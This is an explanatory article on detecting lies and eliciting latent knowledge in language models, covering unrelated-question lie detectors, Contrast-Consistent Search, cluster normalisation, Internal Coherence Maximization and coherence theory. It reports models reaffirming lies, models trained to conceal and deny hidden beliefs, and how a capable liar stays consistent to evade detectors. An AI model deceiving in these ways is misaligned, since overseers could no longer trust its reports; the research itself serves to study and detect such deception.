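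Asking a model directly whether it lied is little use. GPT-3.5 never admitted a lie when the researchers asked "Did you just lie?", and it reaffirmed its lies in more than 80% of cases under various follow-up questions, although nobody had told it to. The researchers therefore tried 48 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the suspected lie. Some were about lying ("Is it ever wrong to lie?"), some were about facts ("Is Venezuela located in Asia?"), and others had no right answer, such as a request to choose randomly between yes and no. After each reply, they reset the conversation to the point just after the suspected lie, so that no reply could affect the next. A simple classifier, trained on lies and honest answers from GPT-3.5, then used the 48 replies to estimate whether the model had lied.

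The AUROC was above 0.99 for lies about new topics. It was 0.76 for role-plays that gave the model a reason to lie but didn't tell it to, such as selling a dog breed prone to illness. When a user suggested a wrong answer and the model agreed, the AUROC was 0.42. Using the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of the words raised it to 0.74.

This detector detects a tendency to continue lying, not contradictions. When the researchers replaced an honest model's right answers with wrong ones, the detector still gave a low probability of lying. It therefore can't find ordinary mistakes, and it may miss a model that tells one lie but is otherwise honest. In the role-plays, a version that used only the factual questions had an AUROC of 0.53, close to guessing.

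### Why a capable liar can stay consistent

A capable liar can avoid contradictions that a mistaken model would not notice. If a model mistakenly dates a bridge to 1937, asking who was mayor when it opened may expose the error, because the model has no reason to adjust its answer to match the date. A model that is lying about the date can work out who was mayor in 1937 and name that person. A liar can therefore make its replies as likely to agree after a false answer as after a true one, in which case agreement is no evidence of truth.

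Lying consistently is harder when the questions come in separate conversations, because the model can't see its earlier answers. An invented story may then vary from one conversation to the next. But a simple denial requires no memory, and training can make a model give the same denial every time.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested lie detectors on models with this kind of training. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, on which guessing scores 0.5. For models that lied because of a prompt, the method of unrelated questions had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85. The researchers then trained 13 models to conceal a belief or behaviour. Some, for example, assumed that the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. On the 13 models, balanced accuracy was 0.50. The AUROC also fell, from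 0.93 to 0.62, so a better threshold would not have solved the problem. The method also did poorly when a prompt rather than training produced the lies about gender, so the kind of lie mattered as well.

The best detector was another language model that read the trained models' written reasoning, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The study's design partly explains this figure, because Cooney and colleagues used the same reasoning to verify that the models held the hidden beliefs, and removed responses whose reasoning showed no clear sign of them.

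The models' behaviour on other tasks could also contradict their denials. One model denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly, but used the feminine form of "pleased" when translating "I was very pleased with the trip" into French. On new questions where gender was relevant, the models built on Qwen 3.6 27B relied on the hidden assumption 78% of the time, in either their reasoning or their output. To avoid contradicting its denials, such a model would have to stop acting on the assumption wherever a user could see the result.

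## Using logical consistency to find truth in a model's activations

A model can give consistent but false answers if it has learned to deny something true or to repeat a popular misconception from human writing. Its activations might still contain the right answer. Researchers could look for it with a probe, but training one normally requires statements that people have already labelled true or false. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which replaces these labels with the logical constraint that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true.

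### How Contrast-Consistent Search works

The method starts from a list of yes-or-no questions without their answers.

1. The software writes each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". For example, "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" form a pair, in which one text is true and the other false.
2. The model reads each text, and the software records the activations at the last token from one of the model's layers (its successive stages of computation).
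3. The software averages the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtracts this average from each of them. It does the same for the "No" texts.
4. A probe turns the adjusted activations of each text into a probability that the text is true.
5. Training adjusts the probe until the two probabilities in each pair add up to about one and are not both near one half.

The subtraction matters because the texts in a pair differ in their last word as well as in their truth. Suppose one activation is 5 after "Yes" and −5 after "No", plus 1 if the text is true and minus 1 if it is false. The "Yes" texts then have values of 6 or 4, and the "No" texts −4 or −6. Without the subtraction, a probe could satisfy the constraint just by detecting "Yes". If half of the questions have the answer "yes", the "Yes" texts average 5 and the "No" texts average −5. Subtracting each group's average from its values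 leaves 1 for every true text and −1 for every false one.

The probe computes

p(x) = σ(θ · φ(x) + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here φ(x) is the list of adjusted activations, θ is a list of weights and b is a single number. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probability depends on how far along that direction the text's activations lie.

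If x⁺ is the "Yes" text and x⁻ the "No" text, training minimises the average over all pairs of the loss

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could satisfy this by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to zero. The table shows the loss for several pairs.

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | First term | Second term | Loss |
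|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For the question about cats, the first row is right and the second is wrong, but both rows have the same loss. Reversing the sign of b and of every weight turns each probability p into 1 − p, so a pair that adds up to one still does. CCS can therefore sort questions into two groups, but it can't tell which group has the answer "yes".

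Burns and colleagues labelled the groups in whichever way better matched the answer key, so the accuracy they report can't fall below 50%. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) similarly picks the direction with the higher AUROC. Burns and colleagues also describe a way to label the groups without the key. If the probe puts statements A and B in different groups, one is true and the other false, so "A and B" is false and "A or B" is true. The group containing "A and B" is therefore the false one, provided the model understands such combinations.

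To answer a question, the probe averages its two estimates of the probability of "yes", p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). For example, if p(x⁺) is 0.9 and p(x⁻) is 0.2, the estimates are 0.9 and 0.8, and their average is 0.85.

### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested six models, all now very old, on ten sets of questions on topics such as film reviews, news and common sense. They left one model out of the averages because it had seen most of these sets in training. Across the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Choosing the answer to which the model assigned a higher probability, after correcting for any general preference for one answer, was right 67.2% of the time. A probe trained on labelled answers reached 83.7%, so the activations contained a lot of useful information that CCS missed. CCS was least accurate, at 61.7%, on GPT-J, the only one of the six that generates text in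 the same basic way as today's chatbots.

In another test, the researchers put absurd answers before each question, such as a claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that a model's activations can hold a better answer than its output. But most of the other models were barely affected. Putting correct answers before the questions also had much the same effect as putting absurd ones there, so UnifiedQA may have been confused by the unusual prompt.

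Principal component analysis (PCA), a simpler method, did almost as well as CCS. PCA finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. Burns and colleagues applied it to the differences between the adjusted activations in each pair, and it scored 70.1%, although it has no rule that probabilities must add up to one.

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain why the two methods tend to agree. Let X and Y be the positions of the "Yes" and "No" texts along some direction. Both average zero after the subtraction, so the variance of their difference is

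Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

where E denotes an average over pairs. The first two terms are large when texts lie far from zero, which lets the probe give confident probabilities. The last term adds to the variance when the texts in a pair lie on opposite sides of zero, which makes their probabilities consistent. So a direction with high variance also tends to have a low CCS loss, and both methods favour whatever difference within the pairs is most salient, meaning most strongly represented in the activations. They find truth only if truth is that difference.

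### Why other features satisfy the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss does not single out truth. Take any feature h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, for example whether the question is about animals. Now imagine a probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The two probabilities always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so the loss is

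[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0 + 0

This probe answers "yes" to every question about animals and "no" to every other question, and no probe can have a lower loss.

Farquhar and colleagues' second theorem concerns imperfect probes. We can change any probe's answer to any question by replacing both probabilities in the pair with one minus their values. For example, 0.8 and 0.3 become 0.2 and 0.7. If we correct a small flaw in the loss's second term, this change leaves the loss the same. The original term rewards probabilities near 0 but not near 1, so a probe that always answers 0.4 has a lower loss (0.20) than one that always answers 0.5 (0.25) or 0.6 (0.40). They replaced it with the square of the smallest of p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike.

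The theorems show that misleading probes exist, but not that training will find them. A probe that only weights and adds activations can't represent every feature. It also needs a feature that differs between the two texts in a pair, but the subject of a question is the same in both.

But a feature shared by both texts can create such a difference if it changes how the model represents the last word of the answer. Suppose both texts end with the extra word "Banana" in half of the pairs and "Shed" in the other half. Suppose an activation is 5 for "Yes" and −5 for "No" when "Banana" follows, but 3 and −3 when "Shed" follows. The averages are 4 for "Yes" and −4 for "No". Subtracting them leaves 1 and −1 for the "Banana" pairs and −1 and 1 for the "Shed" pairs. The texts in each pair now have opposite values, as the loss requires, but which text has the positive value depends only on the extra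 word.

### Banana, shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. They used prompts that asked whether a film review was positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each one. CCS and PCA had done well on the unaltered prompts, but on the altered ones they classified only half of the reviews correctly. PCA sorted the prompts by the added word instead. So did many of the 50 CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy, although the probes differed only in their random starting weights.

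In a more realistic version, each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice. The prompt described her as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave the review and either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but predicted the review's sentiment poorly. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may have detected whether the last word of the prompt matched the word attributed to Alice, rather than her opinion. With a model further trained to follow instructions, the prompt had to repeat her opinion several times to get a similarly clear result.

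A third experiment rules out simple word matching. The task was to choose the topic of a short text, and worked examples showed Alice giving wrong answers whenever the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. The final question did not state her answer. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes for Chinchilla still gave the answer Alice would give, while on other texts the probes were mostly right. CCS did not show this pattern on the two other models. PCA gave mostly right answers even on texts about companies.

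Alice's opinions are a harder problem than "Banana" because they can be logically consistent. A character who believes that a text is about a company will reject the claim that it is not, and a sensible character's beliefs are also consistent under "and" and "or", so stricter logical tests would not exclude these opinions. Burns has suggested that a model may contain few truth-like features of this kind, so researchers could list them and work out which one represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect there to be many, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet.

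### Probes that fail on negated statements

CCS can also fail without an added distraction. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) applied it to LLaMA-30B, using pairs of plain statements such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The loss was very low, between 0.003 and 0.013 depending on the layer, but accuracy was only 50 to 57%, where 50% is the minimum possible.

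In the last layer, the probe gave an average probability of 0.97 to statements without a negation and 0.04 to those with one, so it had mostly learned to detect the negation. Subtracting each group's average activation should have prevented this, but the probe was a small neural network instead of a weighted sum, so it could use other differences between the groups, such as how widely their activations are spread.

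The probabilities from Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) do not measure how strongly a model believes something. If the probe assigns 0.6 to a statement and 0.4 to its negation, the loss is 0.16. If it assigns 0.99 and 0.01, the loss is 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the probe towards extreme values even if the model is unsure.

Probes trained on labelled statements also had trouble with negation. Following earlier work by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, Levinstein and Herrmann trained such probes on statements about animals, cities and other subjects. A probe of the last layer classified 82.6% of new statements about science correctly, but only 40.8% of negated versions of such statements, which is worse than guessing. A probe that ignored the word "not" would have scored about 17% on the negated statements, so this one seems to have responded to it only weakly. Adding the original science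 statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated science statements to only 52.6%.

Herrmann and Levinstein conclude that the probes had found something that coincides with truth in simple sentences. If every true statement in the training set is also commonly believed, researchers cannot use labels to tell whether a probe has found "true" or "true and commonly believed". The rules of probability don't help either, because the chance that a statement is true and commonly believed and the chance that it is false or not commonly believed always add up to one. Adding negations to a dataset is easy, but Herrmann and Levinstein observe in their later paper that other properties that coincide with truth are harder to remove.

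### Normalising each cluster separately

Laurito and colleagues developed a way to remove distractions like "Banana" without knowing what they are. Their method, cluster normalisation, changes how CCS adjusts the activations:

1. The software averages the activations of the two texts in each pair. One text is true and the other false, so this should cancel out any information about truth, while anything the texts share remains.
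2. A clustering algorithm groups pairs whose averages are similar.
3. Within each cluster, the software subtracts the average of the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text and the average of the "No" texts from each "No" text. It also rescales the activations so that each varies by the same amount.
4. It trains a CCS or PCA probe on the result.

In the example above, the "Banana" pairs would form one cluster, with averages of 5 and −5, and the "Shed" pairs another, with averages of 3 and −3. Subtracting each cluster's averages leaves zero for every text, so the extra word no longer separates the texts. If truth also affected the activations, that effect would remain.

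The table shows the percentage of film reviews that probes of the model Mistral-7B classified correctly.

| Distraction | CCS | CCS with clusters | PCA | PCA with clusters | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's opinion | 56 | 77 | 68 | 69 | 85 |

Clustering helped in three of the four comparisons and made almost no difference in the fourth. The original problem was also milder than Farquhar and colleagues had found. For Mistral-7B, only a few CCS probes followed Alice's opinion, but most still did no better than chance on the reviews.

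Clustering can't remove a distraction that is the same in every prompt. Laurito and colleagues asked Mistral-7B to judge answers to questions designed to trick it. CCS was right 66% of the time with a plain prompt and 76% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and clustering changed neither figure by more than a percentage point. A character who shapes every answer creates no clusters to separate, so the method can't distinguish the model's own knowledge from the knowledge it simulates for the character.

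### Truth directions in more capable models

The failures on negated statements could be due to the models rather than the probes. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this by training four kinds of probe on labelled statements without negations and then applying them to the negated versions. They did this for six topics, such as cities, inventors and Spanish translations, and counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5.

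| Model | Topics on which probes succeeded |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

More capable models did better, and the kind of probe made little difference for them. Bao and colleagues conclude that weaker models lack a consistent truth direction, meaning a single direction that separates true from false statements whether or not they contain a negation. This fits Levinstein and Herrmann's results, which came from an older model. However, an AUROC just above 0.5 is a weak standard, because random guessing would score about 0.5.

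In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on single statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", though they did notably better with "and" on three of the six topics. The probes were detecting a pattern already in the trained model, since the AUROC on statements about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58 when Bao and colleagues replaced the model's parameters with random numbers.

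They also used a probe to filter answers to trivia questions, with 20 sampled answers per question. The filter kept 80.3% of the answers, removing about 35% of the wrong ones and 7% of the right ones. This raised the share of correct answers from 55.3% to 64.1%.

These results make it more plausible that a strong model represents truth in a way a simple probe can detect. But Bao and colleagues trained their probes with labels, so the results don't show that CCS would find the same direction without labels. The researchers add that their probes probably detect an overlap between truth and widely accepted human belief.

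### Correctness and the model's own judgement

Even a direction that works across topics may represent what the model judges to be correct rather than what is correct. The two usually agree, so ordinary accuracy scores can't show which one the direction represents. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, looked at cases where they conflict.

Lu had four models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, answer mathematics problems and questions about film actors eight times each. When a model gave both right and wrong answers to a question, Lu kept one of each. Lu then asked the model, in a separate prompt, whether it believed each answer was correct, and kept only the questions on which it gave both verdicts with at least 70% confidence. The useful cases were right answers that the model judged wrong and wrong answers that it judged right. Lu recorded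 the activations at the end of each answer, before asking for the verdict.

The simplest correctness direction runs from the average activations of wrong answers to those of right ones. Lu computed it on one subject and tested it on the other, using cases where the model endorsed a wrong answer or rejected a right one. In all eight combinations of model and subject, the direction ranked endorsed wrong answers above rejected right ones more often than not, with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.87. In these cases, a direction computed only from correctness labels tracked the model's endorsement more than correctness.

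Lu then separated the influence of the model's judgement from that of correctness. To find a direction for judgement, Lu took the difference between endorsed and rejected answers, once among right answers and once among wrong ones, and averaged the two differences. Lu found a direction for correctness in the same way, by comparing right with wrong answers among endorsed answers and among rejected ones. When applied to the other subject, the judgement direction predicted the model's verdict with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.93. The correctness direction predicted correctness with AUROCs from 0.17 to 0.44, all below chance. The model had rejected every right answer in these cases and endorsed every wrong one, so an AUROC of 0.17 for correctness is also an AUROC of 0.83 for the verdict.

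Lu selected confident disagreements, so the study doesn't show how often such probes mislead in ordinary use. It also doesn't establish whether larger models or more complex probes would do better. But it describes a kind of error that can't be detected by comparing a statement with its negation. If a model accepts a misconception and rejects its negation, a CCS probe that followed these judgements would have almost no loss but give the wrong answer.

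What a direction represents can also change during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, used labelled questions to find a direction in Google's Gemma 3 27B that separated factual from non-factual answers. They included prompts announcing an "opposite day" so that the direction would still work when the model had to give false answers. They then replayed a scripted conversation about chakras in which the model eventually describes itself as a god. After this, for questions related to the conversation, false answers scored as more factual than true ones along the direction. The direction still worked for basic science questions, so testing only those would not have revealed the problem.

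### What negation consistency can identify

Farquhar and colleagues prove in their first theorem that every possible set of answers to a list of yes-or-no questions can have a CCS loss of zero, so requiring consistent answers to each question and its negation excludes none of them. The model and the probe narrow the possibilities, because a simple probe can find only features that the activations represent clearly. CCS therefore finds a prominent way of dividing the questions into two groups, but doesn't identify which group is "yes".

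Rules that connect different questions, such as the one for "and", would usually exclude an arbitrary division like the one by "Banana" and "Shed", but not the beliefs of a consistent character or a consistently mistaken model.

A researcher can detect some of these alternatives by checking the probe against a few known answers. Suppose a probe has learned the opinions of a character who is wrong about 30% of the questions. If the researcher checks ten random questions, the chance that the character is right about all ten is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. But this check won't detect a probe that has learned what well-informed people believe. That probe differs from the truth only on questions those people get wrong, and the researcher has no correct labels for those questions.

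## Labelling a whole dataset by what fits together

Contrast-Consistent Search compares each statement only with its own negation. A stricter requirement is that the labels of different statements fit together. Someone who reads a hundred solutions to mathematics problems, each marked "true" or "false", can often predict the next mark if the marks reflect whether the solutions are correct, but not if the marks are random.

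*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) builds on this idea with a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). ICM labels a whole set of statements true or false, looking for labels that break no simple logical rule and that a base model, one trained only to predict text, can predict from one another. The researchers then fine-tune the model (train it further) on these labels. They developed ICM for tasks that people can't label reliably, on the theory that a base model has already learned concepts such as truthfulness from its training text.

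### The score

To see how well a label fits, the software puts all the other statements and their labels into the prompt as worked examples. It then adds the statement in question and reads off the probability that the model gives to its label. If yᵢ is the label of statement xᵢ, the mutual predictability of the whole set is

P = Σᵢ ln p(yᵢ given xᵢ and all the other labelled statements)

P is zero if the model is certain of every label given the others, and negative otherwise.

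Labels that are all the same are also easy to predict, so the score includes a penalty for contradictions. Let I be the number of conflicts, meaning pairs of labels that break a rule. One rule is that two different answers to the same problem can't both be true. Another is that "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true. The full score is

U = α·P − I

where α sets the weight of predictability against conflicts. Wen and colleagues started with α = 50 and sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30.

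They illustrate the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests (automatic checks on a program) is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

The first two statements must have opposite labels, and so must the last two, which leaves four of the 16 possible combinations. The table shows three of these and one that breaks the rules, with invented probabilities and α = 50.

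| Labels of statements 1 to 4 | Probability of each label given the others | P | Conflicts | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false, true, false, true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 0 | −10.3 |
| true, false, true, false | 0.80 | −0.89 | 0 | −44.6 |
| false, true, true, false | 0.50 | −2.77 | 0 | −138.6 |
| true, true, true, true | 0.97 | −0.12 | 2 | −8.1 |

The third row scores badly because favouring both honesty and cheating on tests doesn't fit any single idea of harmlessness. The second row follows a single idea, but it is the opposite of "harmless", so a model that has learned the word's meaning assigns these labels a lower probability. Contrast-Consistent Search can't distinguish a concept from its opposite.

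The last row has the highest score despite its two conflicts. With α at 50, a conflict lowers the score only as much as a 2% fall in the probability of one label, since e^(−1/50) ≈ 0.98. Wen and colleagues found that maximising U alone left many conflicts, so their search also removes them directly.

### The search

A set of n statements has 2ⁿ possible labellings, far too many to try. ICM therefore builds up the labels one at a time:

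1. The software gives random labels to eight statements and repairs any conflicts among them.
2. It picks another statement, usually an unlabelled one that shares a rule with a labelled one. It can also return to a statement that already has a label.
3. It gives the statement whichever label the model finds more probable in light of the others.
4. If the new label conflicts with an old one, the software tries every permitted pair of labels for the two statements and keeps the pair with the highest score.
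5. It compares U before and after these changes. If U has risen, it keeps them. If U has fallen by d, it keeps them with probability e^(−d/T), and otherwise undoes them.
6. It returns to step 2.

T is a "temperature", unrelated to the one used for sampling text. It starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on, a technique called simulated annealing. The search has a 61% chance of accepting a change that lowers U by 5 at the first step, but only about a 2% chance at the thousandth. Accepting some bad changes early on helps the search leave a labelling that no single change would improve.

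The repair in step 4 comes before the comparison in step 5 so that a correct new label can overturn an incorrect old one. Without the repair, a new label that contradicted several earlier mistakes would probably lower the score and be rejected.

Every new label adds a negative number to P, so U rises only if the label makes the others easier to predict. A label with a probability of 0.9 by itself lowers U by 5.3 points when α is 50 and by 2.1 when α is 20. This fits Wen and colleagues' experience that a high α usually gave better labels but made the search reject many proposed labels. The search took two to four attempts per statement on average.

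### Accuracy compared with true labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on Llama 3.1 base models, using the 8-billion-parameter version for mathematics and the 70-billion-parameter version for the other tasks. They fine-tuned the models on about 2,000 to 2,600 labelled examples and tested them on new examples. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | ICM labels | Labels from people or an answer key | GPT-4o's labels | Contrast-Consistent Search |
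|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (claims about common misconceptions) | 90.9 | 92.0 | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| GSM8K (solutions to school mathematics problems) | 77.0 | 78.1 | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| Alpaca (which of two replies is more helpful and harmless) | 68.0 | 65.5 | 65.2 | 53.0 |

ICM came within about one percentage point of the answer key on the first two tasks and scored far higher than Contrast-Consistent Search on all three. This was despite Contrast-Consistent Search having an advantage, because the researchers used the key to choose the best layer for its probes and to decide which group of answers was "true".

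On Alpaca, ICM did better than human labels, but the answer key there is also human opinion. Each training label came from one person, while the key was the majority view of four people. ICM's labels therefore predicted the majority view better than individual people's labels did.

Another task was to decide which of two blog posts a man had written. ICM's accuracy was about 80%, the same as with true labels. Five human annotators gave labels that never contradicted one another, but their accuracy was only 60%.

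Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied ICM to everyday moral judgements, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. With each of four base models, its labels matched those of human participants at least 81% of the time. It did less well on judgements about which of two experiences is more pleasant, where it raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B only from 52% to 60%. The main dataset records what the participants thought, and its creators do not present it as a standard of right and wrong. ICM can evidently recover a human consensus, but consensus is weaker evidence of truth on questions where many people share a mistake than it is in arithmetic.

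Wen and colleagues showed that ICM can also work with a large commercial model, using the base version of Claude 4 Sonnet. They labelled 5,000 comparisons between replies this way and used the labels to train a reward model, which scores an assistant's replies during training. The long replies would not all fit into one prompt, so they split the data into parts and relabelled each part in turn, using a model fine-tuned on the labels for all the other parts. The assistant trained with this reward model scored as well on average as one trained with high-quality human labels. It did better on conversation and safety, and worse on mathematics and code.

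### A preference the model could not guess

To find the method's limits, Wen and colleagues designed a task it should fail. They imagined a person who likes poems about the sun, and created pairs of poems in which exactly one contains the word "sun". That poem was always the right answer, but the prompt asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing.

ICM's search starts from random labels and follows the model's existing judgment of what makes a good poem, which has nothing to do with the sun. It therefore doesn't find the sun labels, even though they break no rule and a model given enough of them might well predict the rest. ICM can find only a concept that is already salient to the model, and if several concepts fit the prompt, it will probably find the most salient one.

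### Which part of the method does the work

Removing the logical rules made the results only moderately worse on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca the search almost always collapsed into giving every statement the same label. Runs that did not collapse were often as accurate as before, so Wen and colleagues concluded that the rules mainly prevent collapse and that mutual predictability matters most.

They also compared ICM's labels with equally accurate labels whose errors were random. The model gave better answers when its worked examples used ICM's labels. The researchers suspect this is because ICM's labels agree better with the model's own understanding of the task. If so, ICM's mistakes are consistent with its correct labels, which makes them less disruptive as examples but means the score can't detect them.

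In a January 2026 post, *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues compared the method with simpler ones on the same datasets. They measured how much each method closed the gap between the untrained model's score and the score with true labels. For example, if the model scores 50% without help and 70% with true labels, a method that scores 66% closes 80% of the gap.

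Putting worked examples with random labels into the prompt closed 53 to 93% of the gap, depending on the dataset. Even wrongly labelled examples show a base model what kind of question to expect and how to answer it. On Alpaca, one example with a random label worked almost as well as true labels. On GSM8K, random labels gave at most about 61% accuracy and true labels about 68%, so whether the labels were correct also mattered on that dataset.

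The best simple method combined logical rules with bootstrapping, in which a model's earlier answers serve as examples for its later ones:

1. The model labels a batch of statements without any examples.
2. For each problem, the software marks the answer with the highest confidence as true, together with any answers that agree with it. It marks those that contradict it as false. If the model thinks every answer is probably false, all of them stay false.
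3. The software puts eight of these labels into the prompt as examples, and the model labels a new batch.
4. After another repair, labels from the second batch become the examples for the final answers.

This closed 83 to 100% of the gap when the labels were used as examples in the prompt, and 91 to 99% in a version that fine-tuned the model. On Alpaca and GSM8K, labels from the first two steps alone were nearly as good for fine-tuning as true labels.

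In these tests the rules prevented collapse and also added information. If a model is confident that one solution to a problem is right, the rule also marks every solution with a different answer as wrong. This need not conflict with Wen and colleagues' ablation. They removed the rules from a method that still maximised mutual predictability, whereas Shrivastava and colleagues added rules to methods that didn't. The rules and mutual predictability may each make up for much of what the other provides. Bootstrapping also favours predictable labels indirectly, because the model chooses each new label based on earlier ones. The results show that ICM's long search is unnecessary on these datasets, but not that predictability is unimportant.

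### Problems with the original results

The result on TruthfulQA relied partly on labelled data. The paper describes the rule for that dataset as "two different answers cannot both be true", but Shrivastava and colleagues found that the rule actually used depended on the answer key. It required two answers to the same question to receive the same label if the key gave them the same label, and opposite labels otherwise.

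One question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host the national government. Four of the answers name London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, and the key gives all four the same label. Under the rule, ICM must label all four true or all four false. A model that can rule out only London, because it hosts the British government, can then label all four correctly. The 90.9% score therefore overstates what ICM can do on this dataset without labels.

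Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM with the published code and original settings. On Alpaca, label accuracy reached about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had finished with 256 statements. A user without an answer key would not know to stop at the peak.

The method also takes a lot of computation, because checking one new label means recalculating the probability of every label already in the set. Labelling n statements takes at least about n²/2 runs of the model, which is 33,000 for 256 statements and 3.3 million for 2,560. Labelling 256 statements with Llama 3.1 70B took hours on four powerful processors, while bootstrapping took about 40 minutes to label 1,000.

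A small flaw in the prompts may have affected many of the scores. The prompts ended with a space, after which Llama models tend to predict a number instead of a word. Removing the space improved the model's answers slightly when it was given no examples, and more when it was given randomly labelled ones.

True labels had a clear advantage with larger training sets. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the number of examples from about 2,000 to about 30,000, fine-tuning on true labels gained roughly 10 percentage points. The simple methods gained less or nothing, and some collapsed to near chance. This is likely because a large set of true labels adds new information to the model, whereas the model's own labels can only elicit information it already has. The researchers did not test ICM at this size.

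### Coherence as joint probability

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that the pretrained model gives to the whole set. If the answers are a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, then

χ = log₂ p(a₁) + log₂ p(a₂ given a₁) + … + log₂ p(aₙ given all the earlier answers)

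In their example, the model is asked which sauce to use on burgers and which to dip fries in. It gives a probability of 0.3 to mayonnaise for both, and 0.175 to each of the four pairs that combine mustard or some other sauce on the burger with ketchup or some other sauce for the fries. Taken separately, mustard on a burger has a probability of 0.35 and mayonnaise 0.3, and ketchup and mayonnaise have the same respective probabilities for fries. But mayonnaise for both is the most probable pair, with a coherence of log₂ 0.3 ≈ −1.74, compared with log₂ 0.175 ≈ −2.51 for mustard and ketchup.

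Choosing the most coherent set of answers maximises the chance that they are all right, which is different from maximising the average number of right answers. If the model's probabilities are accurate, choosing mayonnaise twice, the most coherent pair, gets 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 answers right on average, while choosing mustard and ketchup gets 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.7.

ICM's mutual predictability is similar to this measure, but it predicts each answer from all the others, whereas coherence uses only the earlier ones. The two can disagree when there are few questions. Suppose we reduce the probability of mayonnaise for both to 0.01 and raise each of the other four pairs to 0.2475. Coherence now gives the other pairs a higher score, but mutual predictability still gives mayonnaise the highest, because each mayonnaise answer makes the other certain. If one answer is mustard or ketchup, the other has only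 a 0.5 probability of being either one. A set of unusual beliefs that strongly imply one another, such as a conspiracy theory, could score well on mutual predictability for the same reason. Qiu and colleagues argue that the two measures nearly coincide when there are many weakly related questions, because a few more examples then hardly change the model's predictions.

Their theory also covers debate, in which two copies of a model argue opposite sides and each revises its argument in response to the other. This amounts to a search for a coherent pair of arguments.

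### What the theorem proves

Qiu and colleagues' proofs apply to a method that has some known answers. Suppose that N randomly chosen questions have answers in a key. The method chooses answers to all the questions at once, balancing agreement with the key against a penalty for low coherence. Let L be the coherence of the correct answers without its minus sign, which is also the number of bits needed to describe them using the model's probabilities. At a confidence level of 95%, one of their bounds implies that the share of correct answers is at least

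1 − √((4L + 11.5)/N)

If L is 100 and there are 10,000 known answers, the guarantee is about 80%. If L is 1,000, meaning that the model assigns the true answers a much lower probability, the guarantee falls to about 37%. With too few known answers, there is no useful guarantee.

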